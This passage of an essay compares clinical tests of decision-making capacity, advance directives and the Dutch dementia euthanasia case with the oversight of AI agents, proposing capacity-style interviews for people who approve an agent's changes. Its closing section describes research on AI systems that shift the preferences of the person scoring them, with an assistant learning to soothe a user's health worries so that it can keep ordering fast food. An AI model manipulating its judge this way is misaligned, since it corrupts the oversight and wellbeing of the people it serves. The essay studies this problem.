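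People can lose appreciation without a brain injury. A severely depressed person, for example, might know that a drug helps most people but be sure that it won't help in their own case. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* describes a 1995 study of 92 people in hospital with major depression. Of these, 22 were impaired in at least one of three abilities, and half of the 22 were impaired in appreciation.

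Dementia can impair other abilities more than appreciation. The 76 people with Alzheimer's disease earned about two thirds of the available points for appreciation and less than half for reasoning. The sections aren't equally hard, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that an assessor who checks only whether patients know they are ill will overlook many who can't follow or compare the options.

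Appreciation is also the ability that assessors can most easily abuse, because "lack of insight" can come to mean little more than disagreeing with the doctor. For example, a psychiatrist tells a patient that he is ill and needs medication, and the patient disagrees. The psychiatrist records a lack of insight, concludes that the patient can't appreciate his situation, and discounts his refusal. If the patient had agreed, probably nobody would have assessed him.

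Under Grisso and Appelbaum's criteria, a patient who rejects the diagnosis fails on appreciation only if the belief behind the rejection is seriously irrational or distorts reality, results from impaired thinking or emotion, and affects the decision. A patient who refuses a drug because it made her sick last year passes, even if the doctor thinks her foolish. The assessor has to examine how she reached her choice and must not fail her for the choice itself.

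Two court cases about gangrene show how this works. In 1978, Mary Northern, a 72-year-old in Tennessee, refused to have her feet amputated. She insisted they were black with dirt and would get better. The judges held that she lacked capacity, but added they would have respected her refusal if she had accepted the facts and still preferred death to losing her feet.

C, the patient in the 1994 English case, had paranoid schizophrenia and wrongly believed he had enjoyed an international career in medicine. A surgeon put his chance of survival without amputation at no more than 15%. C accepted that he might die, but said he would rather die with two feet than live with one. The judge upheld his refusal. Both patients were mistaken about something important and made a choice that alarmed their doctors, but only Northern's choice depended on her mistake.

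These cases were easier than most because anyone could see the gangrene. In psychiatry, the diagnosis may be in dispute. A patient might reject the word "schizophrenia" but accept that the voices distress them and that the tablets make the voices quieter. Whether that counts as appreciation depends on how much of the doctor's account the assessor expects the patient to agree with.

### Anorexia and changed values

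Grisso and Appelbaum's answer works when an illness distorts what a person believes, but it is less useful when the illness changes what they care about. For *Competence to Make Treatment Decisions in Anorexia Nervosa* (2006), Jacinta Tan and colleagues interviewed ten girls and young women with anorexia, aged 13 to 21, and the parents of eight of them. The patients generally did well on the MacCAT-T. They understood their illness, knew that it could kill them and could reason about treatment.

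But in longer interviews, some described priorities that the MacCAT-T had not recorded as a problem. One patient said she had not wanted to die but had not much minded the prospect, because losing weight mattered more to her. Refusing food is logical given that priority. Tan and colleagues suggested that anorexia can compromise a person's competence by changing their values, and that the usual legal tests do not detect this.

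Ten young people are too few to show how common the problem is. A serious objection to acting on it is that if doctors may overrule patients whose values seem to come from an illness, they could overrule almost anyone whose priorities they find strange enough. Tan and colleagues relied on where the value came from, not how odd it was. But doctors diagnose anorexia partly from the value the patient places on being thin, so they risk circular reasoning if they then use the diagnosis to show that the value is not really hers.

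Evidence from other times in the patient's life could resolve this circularity. Examples are what she cared about before she fell ill and whether, after recovering, she is horrified by the priorities she had while ill. The interview records only what she thinks today. Some patients address this problem by writing instructions, called advance directives, while they are well.

### An interview for overseers

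An organisation could give overseers a short version of the MacCAT-T before an important approval. For example, suppose an AI agent proposes changing an online pharmacy's live software so that the site automatically retries failed payments, and an overseer has to approve the change before it reaches customers. Before the overseer decides, a colleague asks them one question for each ability.

| Ability | Question | An answer worth 2 | An answer worth 0 |
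|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | What will this change do, and what could it break? | It retries a payment after a minute. If the first attempt had actually gone through, we could charge someone twice. | It makes payments more reliable. |
| Appreciation | How could this change be faulty without your having noticed? | I only skimmed the part that writes to the database, and I usually miss timing errors. | If there were a problem, I would have seen it. |
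| Reasoning | Why release it to everyone today and not to a few customers first? | A trial would be safer, but payments are failing now and we can undo this in two minutes. | The agent recommended it. |
| Expressing a choice | Do you approve it, reject it or pass it to someone else? | I approve it. | It's probably fine. |

The overseer should answer without the system's help, with the code open but the agent's summary and any chatbot closed, because a fluent summary supplies ready-made answers to the questions on understanding and reasoning. Similarly, in the MacCAT-T, a patient with a good short-term memory can repeat an explanation they have not understood, so the interviewer asks them to explain it in their own words. The colleague should also ask about the real code change, as a clinician using the MacCAT-T normally asks about the patient's real treatment. An overseer who reasons well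 about an invented example may not have looked closely at the actual code.

The appreciation question is the hardest to score. A clinician knows that the patient's arm is paralysed and can compare the patient's answer with that fact, but the colleague has no such diagnosis of the overseer. The best substitute is probably the overseer's record on seeded errors. If an overseer says they rarely miss timing errors but missed four of the last six seeded ones, they have failed to apply the evidence to themselves.

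The dispute over insight could recur here. A manager might tell an overseer who blocks many changes that they don't appreciate how reliable the agent has become. The clinical rule would help protect the overseer, since the manager would have to show that the overseer's belief was badly mistaken and had affected the verdict. An overseer who rejected the change because a similar one had charged customers twice in March would pass this test.

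The interview would also take time, because the colleague has to understand the change too in order to score the first answer, and an agent may propose dozens of changes in a day. The organisation would have to save the interview for changes that are hard to undo, or use it on a random sample. Letting an AI system write the model answers would be faster, but then an overseer who had adopted the system's view would score best.

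It is not known whether overseers who score well would also miss fewer faults. An organisation could test this by seeding errors in outputs, interviewing both the overseers who caught the errors and those who approved the outputs, and comparing the two groups' scores. It should also have two colleagues interview the same overseer separately. If the colleagues disagree as often as Marson's doctors did, the scores are of little use.

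Even a reliable interview would miss a change in values, the same problem that Tan and colleagues found. Suppose that after a year with the agent, an overseer no longer thinks a few double charges matter if the site runs faster. They would score full marks if they explained the proposed change, admitted what they might have missed, compared the options carefully and approved it.

### What European law requires

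The law does not require anything like this interview for overseers. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed legal rules on human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended in July 2026. Companies that supply a high-risk AI system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, decide not to use it or override it, and stop it safely.

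These requirements resemble three of the four abilities. Understanding the system and its output is close to the clinical ability of understanding. Being able to override or stop the system gives the overseer a way to express a choice. Another clause requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely too much on the system, which the Act calls automation bias. This requirement comes closest to appreciation. Nothing in Article 14 corresponds to reasoning, because it doesn't require overseers to have a reason for accepting an output.

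The clause on awareness only requires suppliers to enable awareness, so a written warning might be enough. But someone can know that people in general over-rely on AI without suspecting that they are doing so now, just as a patient can understand a diagnosis without appreciating it. Article 14 does not require anyone to test for this gap.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. This is closer to a standard for the person. But an organisation might check competence and training only when it appoints someone, and the overseer may lose that competence later.

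None of these duties applies yet, because the July amendment postponed them from August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Systems already on the market by then can stay exempt as long as their design doesn't change significantly. The pharmacy's coding agent might never be covered, because the rules apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk.

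Companies already have a duty concerning what their staff know about AI, although the same amendment weakened it. They used to have to ensure that people who operate AI systems for them were sufficiently AI-literate. Now they have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, because, as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains, the old duty burdened smaller firms in particular. Cuatrecasas adds that companies need not bring anyone to a specific level. So as of December 2026, a European company can comply with the parts of the Act that apply to it without finding out whether its overseers can still judge what they approve.

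Guidance from researchers and regulators goes further than the law. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) consider oversight effective if it makes harm from the AI system less likely or less severe. They also say that overseers can intervene only if they understand enough to see that something is wrong and have enough control to do something about it. Their framework has several layers. For example, a senior radiologist might audit the decisions of front-line doctors who use an AI tool to read brain scans.

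Measuring an overseer's results has an advantage over interviewing them, because being articulate doesn't improve the score. But serious harms are usually rare, so a hospital might wait years for enough of them to show that one radiologist's judgment had declined. An interview can raise a doubt before the decision takes effect.

An overseer may also be capable of making a decision but unable to act on it. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, lists common false assumptions about oversight, including that overseers have the authority to decide. Some overseers do not dare to overrule a system in case it turns out to be right. In 2020, when an algorithm lowered about 40% of the exam grades that British teachers had predicted, the exam regulator's external advisory group had no power to change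 the algorithm, and a capacity interview with its members would not have revealed this problem.

The same document describes a study of 27 radiologists who read 50 mammograms with an AI system's suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate. This suggests that rules relying only on the appointment of competent people may not work well.

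### Who bears the cost of a mistake

Capacity law and AI oversight differ most in who a bad decision harms. A patient who makes a bad decision about their own body mainly harms themselves, and many people would consider losing the right to decide a harm in itself. So the law sets a low standard for capacity and presumes that patients meet it. A bad software approval harms customers, patients or the public, who had no say in it, and overseers have no right to make unwise approvals.

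A simple calculation shows how far apart the two bars could be. Let p be the probability that a person can't make the decision. Let R be the harm of wrongly taking it away from them, and L the harm of wrongly leaving it with them. Taking the decision away does less harm on average when

p × L > (1 − p) × R, or p > R / (R + L)

If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%, which matches the Mental Capacity Act's balance of probabilities. For an overseer, R may be small, perhaps an hour's delay while a second person reviews the change. If L is nine times as large, the threshold falls to 10%. The organisation should then bring in the second person even though the overseer is probably fine.

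This reverses the medical presumption that a patient has capacity unless there is evidence otherwise. An organisation would instead need evidence that an overseer has capacity. The standard for capacity should also rise with the stakes of the decision, as Buchanan and Brock proposed for patients. Their proposal is controversial in medicine because it makes it harder for patients to refuse treatment, but overseers have no comparable freedom to lose. Article 14 already requires oversight measures to match the risks of the system.

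Some of the law's other protections still make sense. Assessing one decision at a time is better than declaring someone unfit in general, since an overseer might judge database code badly and web pages well. Helping people before judging them takes little effort, and a tired overseer who fails the interview on Friday evening may pass it on Monday. But the Act's requirement of an impairment of the mind or brain must be dropped, because working with AI may have changed a healthy person's judgment.

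### Screening older doctors

Medicine's rules for its own staff are a closer model because clinicians, like overseers, can harm other people if their judgment declines. In 2016 Yale New Haven Hospital in Connecticut began requiring clinicians aged 70 or over to take eye and neuropsychological tests when they applied to renew their right to practise there, and every two years after that. Clinicians had to take the tests even if they had noticed no problem and nobody had complained.

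*Cognitive testing of older clinicians prior to recredentialing* (Cooney and Balcezak, 2020) reported that 18 clinicians, 12.7% of those screened, had deficits that could impair their ability to practise. According to The Hospitalist, six retired and the other 12 agreed to work only under close supervision.

Colleagues had missed some of these cases. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) noted that some of the clinicians had previously unreported problems, and JAMA Performance Improvement's *The Aging Clinician* describes several as profoundly affected although nobody had suspected them. Hospital staff watch each other work every day and know what cognitive decline looks like, yet they can miss it, so an organisation should not count on colleagues to notice an overseer's decline.

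According to HealthLeaders, a committee of four reviewed the test results, which were not a simple pass or fail. Its members were the hospital's current and previous chief medical officers, a geriatrician and the neuropsychologist who had done the testing. The committee recommended clinicians with normal scores for the usual renewal, and also recommended those whose scores were only slightly low. An organisation could treat overseers in the same graded way. An overseer with a slightly low score might keep their job and be tested again sooner, while another might need a second reviewer for certain kinds of change.

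The programme has also led to a long legal dispute. In February 2020 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US laws against workplace discrimination, sued the hospital. According to Relias Media's *EEOC Sues Hospital for Mandatory Exams for Employees at Age 70 Years*, the EEOC alleged that the hospital tested people because of their age alone, without any sign that their abilities had declined. The EEOC also objected under disability law, which allows employers to require medical examinations only if they are job-related and necessary for the business.

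Both sides in the lawsuit have a reasonable case. Employment Practices Solutions' *EEOC Lawsuit Against Yale for Age Discrimination Will Proceed* (2026) reports that both accept age as the single greatest indicator of cognitive decline, and that decline can be hard to detect. The hospital argued that assessing older clinicians individually would be impossible or highly impractical. But an average can be a poor guide to one person. A review quoted by the Association of American Medical Colleges found that mean cognitive ability falls by more than 20% between the ages of 40 and 75, but that some older doctors keep their skills while others are profoundly impaired. Because Yale tested only people aged 70 and over, its results can't show how many younger colleagues would have had low scores.

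The hospital's weakest point may be its lack of evidence that the tests protect patients. Bloomberg Law's *Yale Lacks Proof Testing Older Doctors Aided Safety, EEOC Says* (2022) reported that the EEOC told the court in March 2022 that the hospital had admitted this. The court did not let the agency seek an early ruling in its favour on those grounds. In October 2026 it refused to decide the case for either side without a trial, so the policy's legality is still unsettled. Hennepin Healthcare in Minnesota has settled a similar EEOC complaint. Such programmes are common, and Becker's *Some older physicians are opting for retirement over cognitive tests* gives an estimate of 200 across the United States.

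Screening overseers could avoid some of these problems. The organisation would test people because of their exposure to an AI system, whatever their age, and could include managers who approve the system's work. It could also test the job itself by seeding errors and measuring whether overseers catch them. A neuropsychological test measures memory and attention, so someone has to argue that doctors with low scores do their job worse. Linking seeded-error results to an overseer's job takes much less argument.

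In another respect the organisation would have a weaker case than Yale. Both sides in the lawsuit accept that cognitive decline becomes more likely with age, but there is much less evidence that exposure to AI harms trained people's judgment. The best study of professionals, the one of colonoscopies in Poland, could not establish the cause. Taking experienced overseers off their work just because they had used a system for two years would be acting on a suspicion, so the organisation could more easily justify testing them.

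*Cognitive Screening for Senior Physicians* argues for screening doctors' health throughout their careers instead of using rules based on age. This would be fairer because everyone would take the same tests. It would also let doctors compare a 70-year-old's score with the same person's score at 50, and so detect decline in a brilliant doctor whose current score is average.

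## Values stated before an illness

A capacity interview records what a patient wants today, so it cannot show whether an illness such as anorexia has changed what the patient cares about. People who expect to lose their judgment can write down what they want beforehand. If they later want something else, doctors and relatives can compare the two wishes but must still decide which one to follow.

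### How an advance directive works

An advance directive is a set of instructions that a person gives while capable, for others to follow if the person loses capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes two kinds. In one, the person names a surrogate to make decisions for them. In the other, often called a living will, the person states which treatments they would want or refuse.

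People must have capacity when they make a directive. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act lets adults refuse a treatment in advance. A refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be in writing, be signed in front of a witness, and state that it applies even if the person's life is at risk. Miller, Dresser and Kim (2018) note in *Advance Euthanasia Directives in the Spotlight* that people often write directives asking for euthanasia after a diagnosis of dementia, when the disease may already have affected their capacity.

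A directive takes effect once the person has lost capacity for the decision and the situation they described has arisen. Until then, doctors ask the patient. Pope (2023) notes that someone who can't make a complex decision may still be able to appoint a surrogate.

Doctors and surrogates then have to interpret what the person wrote. For example, a man who wrote "no machines" may have been thinking of years in a coma, but now needs a ventilator for three days to get over pneumonia. If the directive doesn't settle the matter, the usual legal rule is substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen, based on their past decisions and values. If nobody knows enough about the patient to do this, doctors and surrogates instead choose what would generally be best for the patient. Even when patients have stated their wishes, their records may not reflect them. *End-of-life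 decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the care orders in patients' records agreed with their stated preferences only 30.2% of the time.

People can revoke a directive while they still have capacity, and under the Mental Capacity Act they don't have to do it in writing. A refusal is invalid under the Act if the person has since done something clearly inconsistent with it, but the wording leaves open whether this includes things they do after losing capacity. If a woman who refused antibiotics in advance now has severe dementia and holds out her hand for the tablet, she may have changed her mind, or she may take anything a nurse offers.

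### Asking to be overruled

Some people with a recurring mental illness want their directive to stay in force even if they later resist it. They can write a self-binding directive, in which they consent in advance to compulsory admission or treatment during a future crisis. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that a member of the treatment team also signs it, and that the person cannot revoke it in the circumstances it was written for. These directives are also called Ulysses contracts, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The Netherlands has had legal rules for them since 2008, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023).

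People with bipolar disorder, who have episodes of mania and depression and are often well in between, have a particular reason to state in advance how they want to be treated. Gergel and Owen (2015) explain in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* that these people may know that mania will almost certainly do them enormous damage, and may prefer forced treatment. A woman who once spent her savings in a week of mania might ask her doctors to admit her the next time she goes three nights without sleep and starts buying things she can't afford. When she is well again, she can change or cancel these instructions.

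The difficulty is deciding when to act. If doctors admit her against her will after three bad nights, they may be overruling an adult who still has capacity. If they wait until she has clearly lost capacity, the money may be gone. Some writers would let doctors enforce the directive whether or not she has capacity. Others would use the risk of harm as the test, or treat capacity as a matter of degree.

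*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports an online survey completed by 932 people with the condition. Of these, 77% thought a self-binding statement was a good idea, 13% were neutral and 10% were against. The researchers analysed the reasons given by 565 respondents. Of the 463 supporters among them, 89% said that illness distorted their thinking or decisions. One supporter wrote that they would be "mortified" if doctors overruled their advance plans because of what they said when unwell.

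Opponents mostly had practical worries, such as a plan going out of date, but 40% thought their decisions when ill could still be valid. "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human", one wrote. Another said that mania made them happy and productive, and that no psychiatrist would believe it. The United Nations committee on disability rights also opposes involuntary treatment, and rejects the idea of impaired decision-making capacity altogether.

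The 77% is probably too high. Only 5.6% of the people on the charity's mailing list completed the survey or a parallel one for carers, and respondents first read that some people think such a statement is a good idea. The question was about respecting a person's "advance care plan" during an episode and didn't mention compulsory treatment, so some supporters may have had a milder plan in mind. But many supporters knew what compulsory treatment involves. Of the 193 people who gave reasons and had experienced compulsory detention, 165 were in favour.

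### Whether psychiatric directives help

*Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) tested a gentler kind of directive in France. The study recruited 394 adults with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder who had had a compulsory admission in the past year. Half were offered a peer worker's help in writing a directive. Peer workers have personal experience of mental illness and are employed to support others. The directive covered treatment preferences, early signs of relapse and ways of coping. The other half received their usual care and information about directives.

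Over the next 12 months, 27.0% of the first group had a compulsory admission, compared with 39.9% of the second. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 4 to 22 percentage points. An earlier pooled analysis of five trials had found a reduction of about 25%.

The directives themselves may not explain the whole difference between the groups. At the control group's rate, about 78 people in the first group would have had a compulsory admission, but only 53 did. Only 29 people in the first group used their directive in a crisis, and staff followed it in 22 cases. Even if all 22 directives prevented a compulsory admission, they would not quite account for the difference of 25. Some of the difference probably came from talking to a peer worker or from planning for a crisis, and some may be chance.

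The number of people admitted to hospital for any reason hardly differed, at 70 in the first group and 79 in the second. All 79 had at least one compulsory admission, whereas 17 of the 70 had only voluntary ones. People who had made plans may therefore have been more willing to accept admission when they needed it. France had no formal legal framework for these documents, so the trial can't show what would happen if a directive legally overrode a refusal.

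### How stable preferences are

An advance directive is a good guide only if the person would still want the same thing. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that asked seriously ill patients about their wishes more than once. In 10 of them, at least half the patients changed their preferences.

That figure partly depends on how often researchers ask. If patients have a 15% chance of changing their answer at each follow-up, 15% will have changed it after one follow-up and 48% will have changed it at least once after four. Murali and colleagues found that instability was associated with the number of assessments, and that patients' health, emotional state and understanding of their prognosis also influenced it. A patient who changes an answer after learning what a treatment can achieve is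 better informed than before, but one who changes it during a miserable week may return to the old answer a month later.

Broad goals may last longer than views on prolonging life. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, frail older people rated the importance of six goals three times over 24 weeks. At least 80% gave stable ratings to goals such as comfort and independence, but only 61% did so for extending life. Unfortunately, many directives have to settle whether to extend life. The stable ratings may also hide some change, because most people rated every goal except extending life as important. Someone could continue to value both comfort and independence but change their mind about which to give up first.

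Murali and colleagues conclude that doctors should prepare patients and families to make decisions when they arise, and rely less on wishes recorded in advance. This makes sense for a patient with cancer, who will probably still be able to talk at that point. A patient with severe dementia can't take part, so the family has to decide.

### How well relatives predict

To test whether relatives know what a patient would want, researchers describe an imaginary illness to both. The patient chooses a treatment, and the relative separately predicts the choice. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes Shalowitz and colleagues' (2006) review of 16 such studies, which covered 2,595 pairs. More than 90% of the scenarios in that review involved life-saving or life-sustaining treatment. In the studies of cognitive impairment that *Advance Care Planning in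 the Context of Dementia* reviews, the median agreement between relatives' predictions and patients' choices was 71%.

Raw agreement can overstate how well surrogates know what patients want. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates predicted 76.5% of patients' choices about treatment for a stroke, but the kappa values, which correct for chance, ranged from −0.02 to 0.18. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates were right about 96% of 200 patients. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so always guessing "yes" would have been right 97.5% of the time. A surrogate's opinion is most valuable when the patient wants something unusual, and the surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused the drug.

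Relatives err partly because they mix in their own wishes. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people wanted to respect their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. The evidence is mixed on whether talking about preferences beforehand helps. In one study of 50 pairs, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were more accurate. *I Wish I Knew* cites other research in which discussion mainly made surrogates less likely to answer "don't know", so discussion may increase their confidence more than their accuracy.

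Relatives should not be expected to score 100%, though. Patients themselves often answer differently when researchers ask again, and nobody can check what they would want once they are too ill to say.

### Which self should decide

Suppose the directive is clear and the person who wrote it was well informed, but the patient now seems to want the opposite. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that the earlier self should decide. His best-known example is Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease who struck a medical student as exceptionally happy. Dworkin imagined that, while capable, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness she might get once she had Alzheimer's, or even asking to be killed. If Margo now caught pneumonia, doctors would have to withhold the antibiotics that could cure her. The argument has four premises:

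1. Margo is the same individual as the woman who signed the document.
2. People have a right to make their own choices because this lets them shape their lives by their own values.
3. Margo can no longer shape her life in this way, so what she wants now does not cancel what she chose then.
4. Her earlier values still determine what is good for her.

Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, admits that much of the argument fails without the first premise. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser attacked that premise in the same year. On one influential theory, a person survives only while enough psychological connections, such as memories, link the earlier and later stages of a life. Margo might then be somebody new, and the directive would be one person's instruction about how to treat another. Wijsbek and Nys (2022), in *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People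 with Severe Dementia*, reply that a human being can outlive the mental traits that make someone a person. Families seem to agree, since they grieve over what has happened to the relative they have always known. The philosopher Jeff McMahan accepts that the same individual survives, but argues that the earlier and later selves have less reason to care about each other as the psychological ties between them weaken.

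The second premise concerns why anyone should respect a bad choice. Dworkin argues that we do so to protect people's ability to live by their own values. He rejects the explanation that people usually know their own interests best, because we also let them do what they themselves think is bad for them, such as smoking, or giving up a treatment so that someone else can have it.

Dresser's best-known objection is that the earlier self lacked information. Miller and colleagues, one of whom is Dresser, point out how hard it is to imagine living with dementia, let alone to know when death would be better. If we respect choices because people know what is good for them, this objection is close to decisive, and Dworkin concedes that the case for following a directive would then be very weak. The objection is weaker if we respect choices so that people can live by their own values. The philosopher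 Govert den Hartogh, whom Wijsbek and Nys quote, said that ending up happily watching the children's programme *Teletubbies* would be the culmination of the horror. Learning that people with dementia can be happy would not change a directive based on that view. It might well change the directive of someone who was afraid of suffering, so it matters why a person wrote one.

For the third premise, Dworkin imagines a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a refusal of blood transfusions. Dworkin thinks that if the man begs for blood while in his right mind, doctors should give it to him, even if they are sure he will be appalled tomorrow. But if he begs for it while deranged by an accident, and would recover and be just as appalled, they should withhold it. The man wants the blood and would later regret it in both cases, so the only relevant difference is his capacity. Dworkin concludes that a wish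 can cancel an earlier choice only if the person still has the capacity to run their own life.

People who would give the deranged man blood won't accept this conclusion. His case also differs from dementia in that he would recover and could then say whether he had really changed his mind. People with bipolar disorder can say this after every episode, and many survey respondents with the disorder drew on earlier episodes to explain their support. Margo will never be able to confirm her directive or complain about it.

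The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska disputes the third premise on different grounds. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska (1999) argues that some patients with dementia retain the capacity for autonomy. In an entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jaworska writes that Dworkin conflates the ability to value something with the ability to work out how to act on that value. A man in the middle stages of Alzheimer's may still care deeply about his family but be too confused to arrange a visit. Jaworska thinks that the ability to value is what matters and that a surrogate can help with the rest. In this view, if the man once prized his independence above everything and now cares most about his daughters, his present values should guide his treatment.

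This view requires a way to tell a value from a passing desire. Someone with dementia might badly want a new truck but also want their grandchildren to have the money it would take. A surrogate who refuses to buy the truck would be serving what the person values. But when a patient can barely speak, observers may disagree about whether the patient is expressing a value or a passing desire, and relatives might see values because they hope to.

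The fourth premise depends on a distinction between experiential and critical interests. A person's experiential interests are in having pleasant experiences and avoiding bad ones. Their critical interests are in the things that give their life its meaning, such as a friendship or a project. Dworkin thought critical interests can outlast a person's awareness of them. For example, a sailor who loved his wooden boat has an interest in its survival, and it makes sense to preserve it for his sake even after his death.

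Dresser replies that doctors are deciding about the patient in front of them and can affect only the present and the future. A patient's interests depend on what the patient can still experience and understand. *Remaining True to Ourselves* quotes Dresser as calling it "nonsense" to claim that dignity and privacy affect the well-being of many patients with severe mental impairment. On this view, Margo should get the antibiotics because her life is good for her now.

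Jaworska accepts that critical interests matter but thinks some patients with dementia can still form them. In the encyclopedia entry, Jaworska also argues that a few years of dementia can do only limited damage to the story of a long and successful life, whereas the patient's survival is at stake now. Wijsbek and Nys disagree because they think pleasant experiences alone don't give anyone an interest in living on. Their disagreement is perhaps the hardest to settle by argument, since it concerns what makes any life worth continuing.

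### The Dutch case

In 2016 the Dutch geriatrician Marinou Arends ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with severe dementia, whom Wijsbek and Nys call Mrs Cornel. Dutch law allows doctors to perform euthanasia if they meet certain requirements, including that the request is voluntary and well considered and that the patient is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. Patients aged 16 or over can make the request in writing while they have capacity, and a doctor may act on it once they can no longer express their will.

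Mrs Cornel had watched her mother, who had dementia, spend 12 years in an institution. After her own diagnosis in 2012, she wrote that she wanted euthanasia when she was "still passably conscious" and could no longer live at home with her husband. In 2015 she changed this to "when I deem the time is right". She may have meant to decide for herself while she still could. But Wijsbek and Nys note that the Dutch medical association still required patients to confirm their request just before euthanasia, and that a doctor had told her so.

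She entered a nursing home in March 2016. She had been a teacher, and she treated the other residents as her pupils. When they would not obey and staff intervened, she hit and bit the staff. At night she banged on doors looking for her husband. She said about twenty times a day that she wanted to die. But Arends asked her three times whether she wanted help to die, and she never said yes, once replying that this would be going too far. Arends and two independent doctors agreed that she was suffering unbearably. Arends put a sedative in her coffee without telling her, and when she half rose during the procedure, her son-in-law laid her back down.

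On Dworkin's view, Arends had to establish what Mrs Cornel had chosen while capable. Mrs Cornel's later answers could not cancel that choice, and she did not have to be suffering. The wording of her directive would therefore matter a great deal. Hughes (2020), in *Advance euthanasia directives and the Dutch prosecution*, reports that critics suspected she wanted only to be offered euthanasia while she still had capacity. If so, she never chose what happened to her, and Dworkin's argument does not support it.

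Dresser's view would have required Arends to ask whether death was better for Mrs Cornel than the life she could still have. If it was not, the directive could not justify ending her life. She was anxious or in despair much of the time and cried a lot, which was strong evidence of suffering. But she was calm most mornings, and one doctor who assessed her found her cheerful at times, especially when her husband visited. Miller and colleagues were also troubled that a single doctor could decide whether to deceive and coerce a patient, without a more formal process.

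On Jaworska's view, someone should have found out what Mrs Cornel still valued. She looked for her husband every night, tried to keep order among her pupils, and was ashamed when staff discovered that she had not reached the toilet in time. If these were values and not just habits, she had a claim to be heard, and staff should first have tried to help her live by them, perhaps by giving her more time with her husband. This might not have saved her life. The things she cared about also tormented her, and her daily wish to die would count alongside her answers to Arends. But the secret sedative would be hard to justify, because it took away her last chance to respond.

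A review committee and a medical disciplinary tribunal both criticised Arends and found the directive unclear. The tribunal also held that Arends should have tried to discuss the euthanasia with the patient. A criminal court acquitted Arends in 2019, and the Dutch Supreme Court (2020) upheld the acquittal the following April. It held that a patient must have specifically asked for euthanasia in the event of advanced dementia, but that doctors can consider other circumstances as well as the wording when interpreting the request. They should consult two independent doctors, and may give medication beforehand if the patient might behave unpredictably.

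Hughes thinks this freedom to interpret is risky, because doctors may misremember what a patient told them, and relatives may have conflicts of interest. If a conversation makes a patient's wishes clear, someone can write them into the directive while the patient can still check it.

The Supreme Court followed Dworkin in accepting an earlier request in place of a present one. But it also required unbearable suffering, which can come from the dementia itself, so a doctor could not lawfully end the life of someone as contented as Margo. A doctor must also refuse if the patient's words or behaviour show that their condition is not the one they described. This gives some weight to the present self, though less than Jaworska would. The ruling doesn't settle which self should prevail when the two conflict, because the courts accepted that Mrs Cornel's earlier wishes matched her present interests.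 According to Hughes, Asscher and van de Vathorst (2019), in *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002*, would go further and drop the requirement of present suffering.

Doctors seem to look for cases in which the patient's earlier wishes, present expressions and visible suffering all support euthanasia. *Euthanasia in advanced dementia* examined 14 real cases based on a directive and found that those involved tried to reconcile the three. *No (true) right to die* reports that in 2022, only six people with advanced dementia received euthanasia on the basis of a directive, compared with 282 people with dementia who could still ask for it themselves. Anyone who doubts that a doctor will act on their directive has a reason to ask for euthanasia while they are still capable, even if that means dying earlier than they would like.

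## Standards for AI fixed in advance

Overseers could write down what they require of an AI system's outputs before they start using it, as patients write advance directives before they fall ill. They may later want to accept outputs that this standard would reject, either because they have learned something or because the system has gradually lowered their standards. The organisation then has to decide whether to apply the original standard or the new one.

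### When an AI system can change its judge

AI researchers face a similar choice when they decide what a system should aim for. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that instruction and order her fast food. Her first instruction resembles a self-binding directive, except that the assistant may have helped change her mind. If its developers trained it to maximise her eventual satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than urging her to eat well.

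The usual model of such decisions, a Markov decision process, has one reward function that scores every step. Carroll and colleagues let the scoring change. Their model has five parts, which they write as ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

- S is the set of situations the world can be in.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in.
- A is the set of actions the AI system can take.
- T gives the probability of each next situation and next cognitive state, given the current ones and the system's action.
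- R_θ is the reward function that a person in cognitive state θ uses to score a step.

The cognitive state θ covers anything that affects the person's scores, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. For an overseer, it would include their standard and how tired they are. Because T also covers θ, the system's action can change how the person scores its next one.

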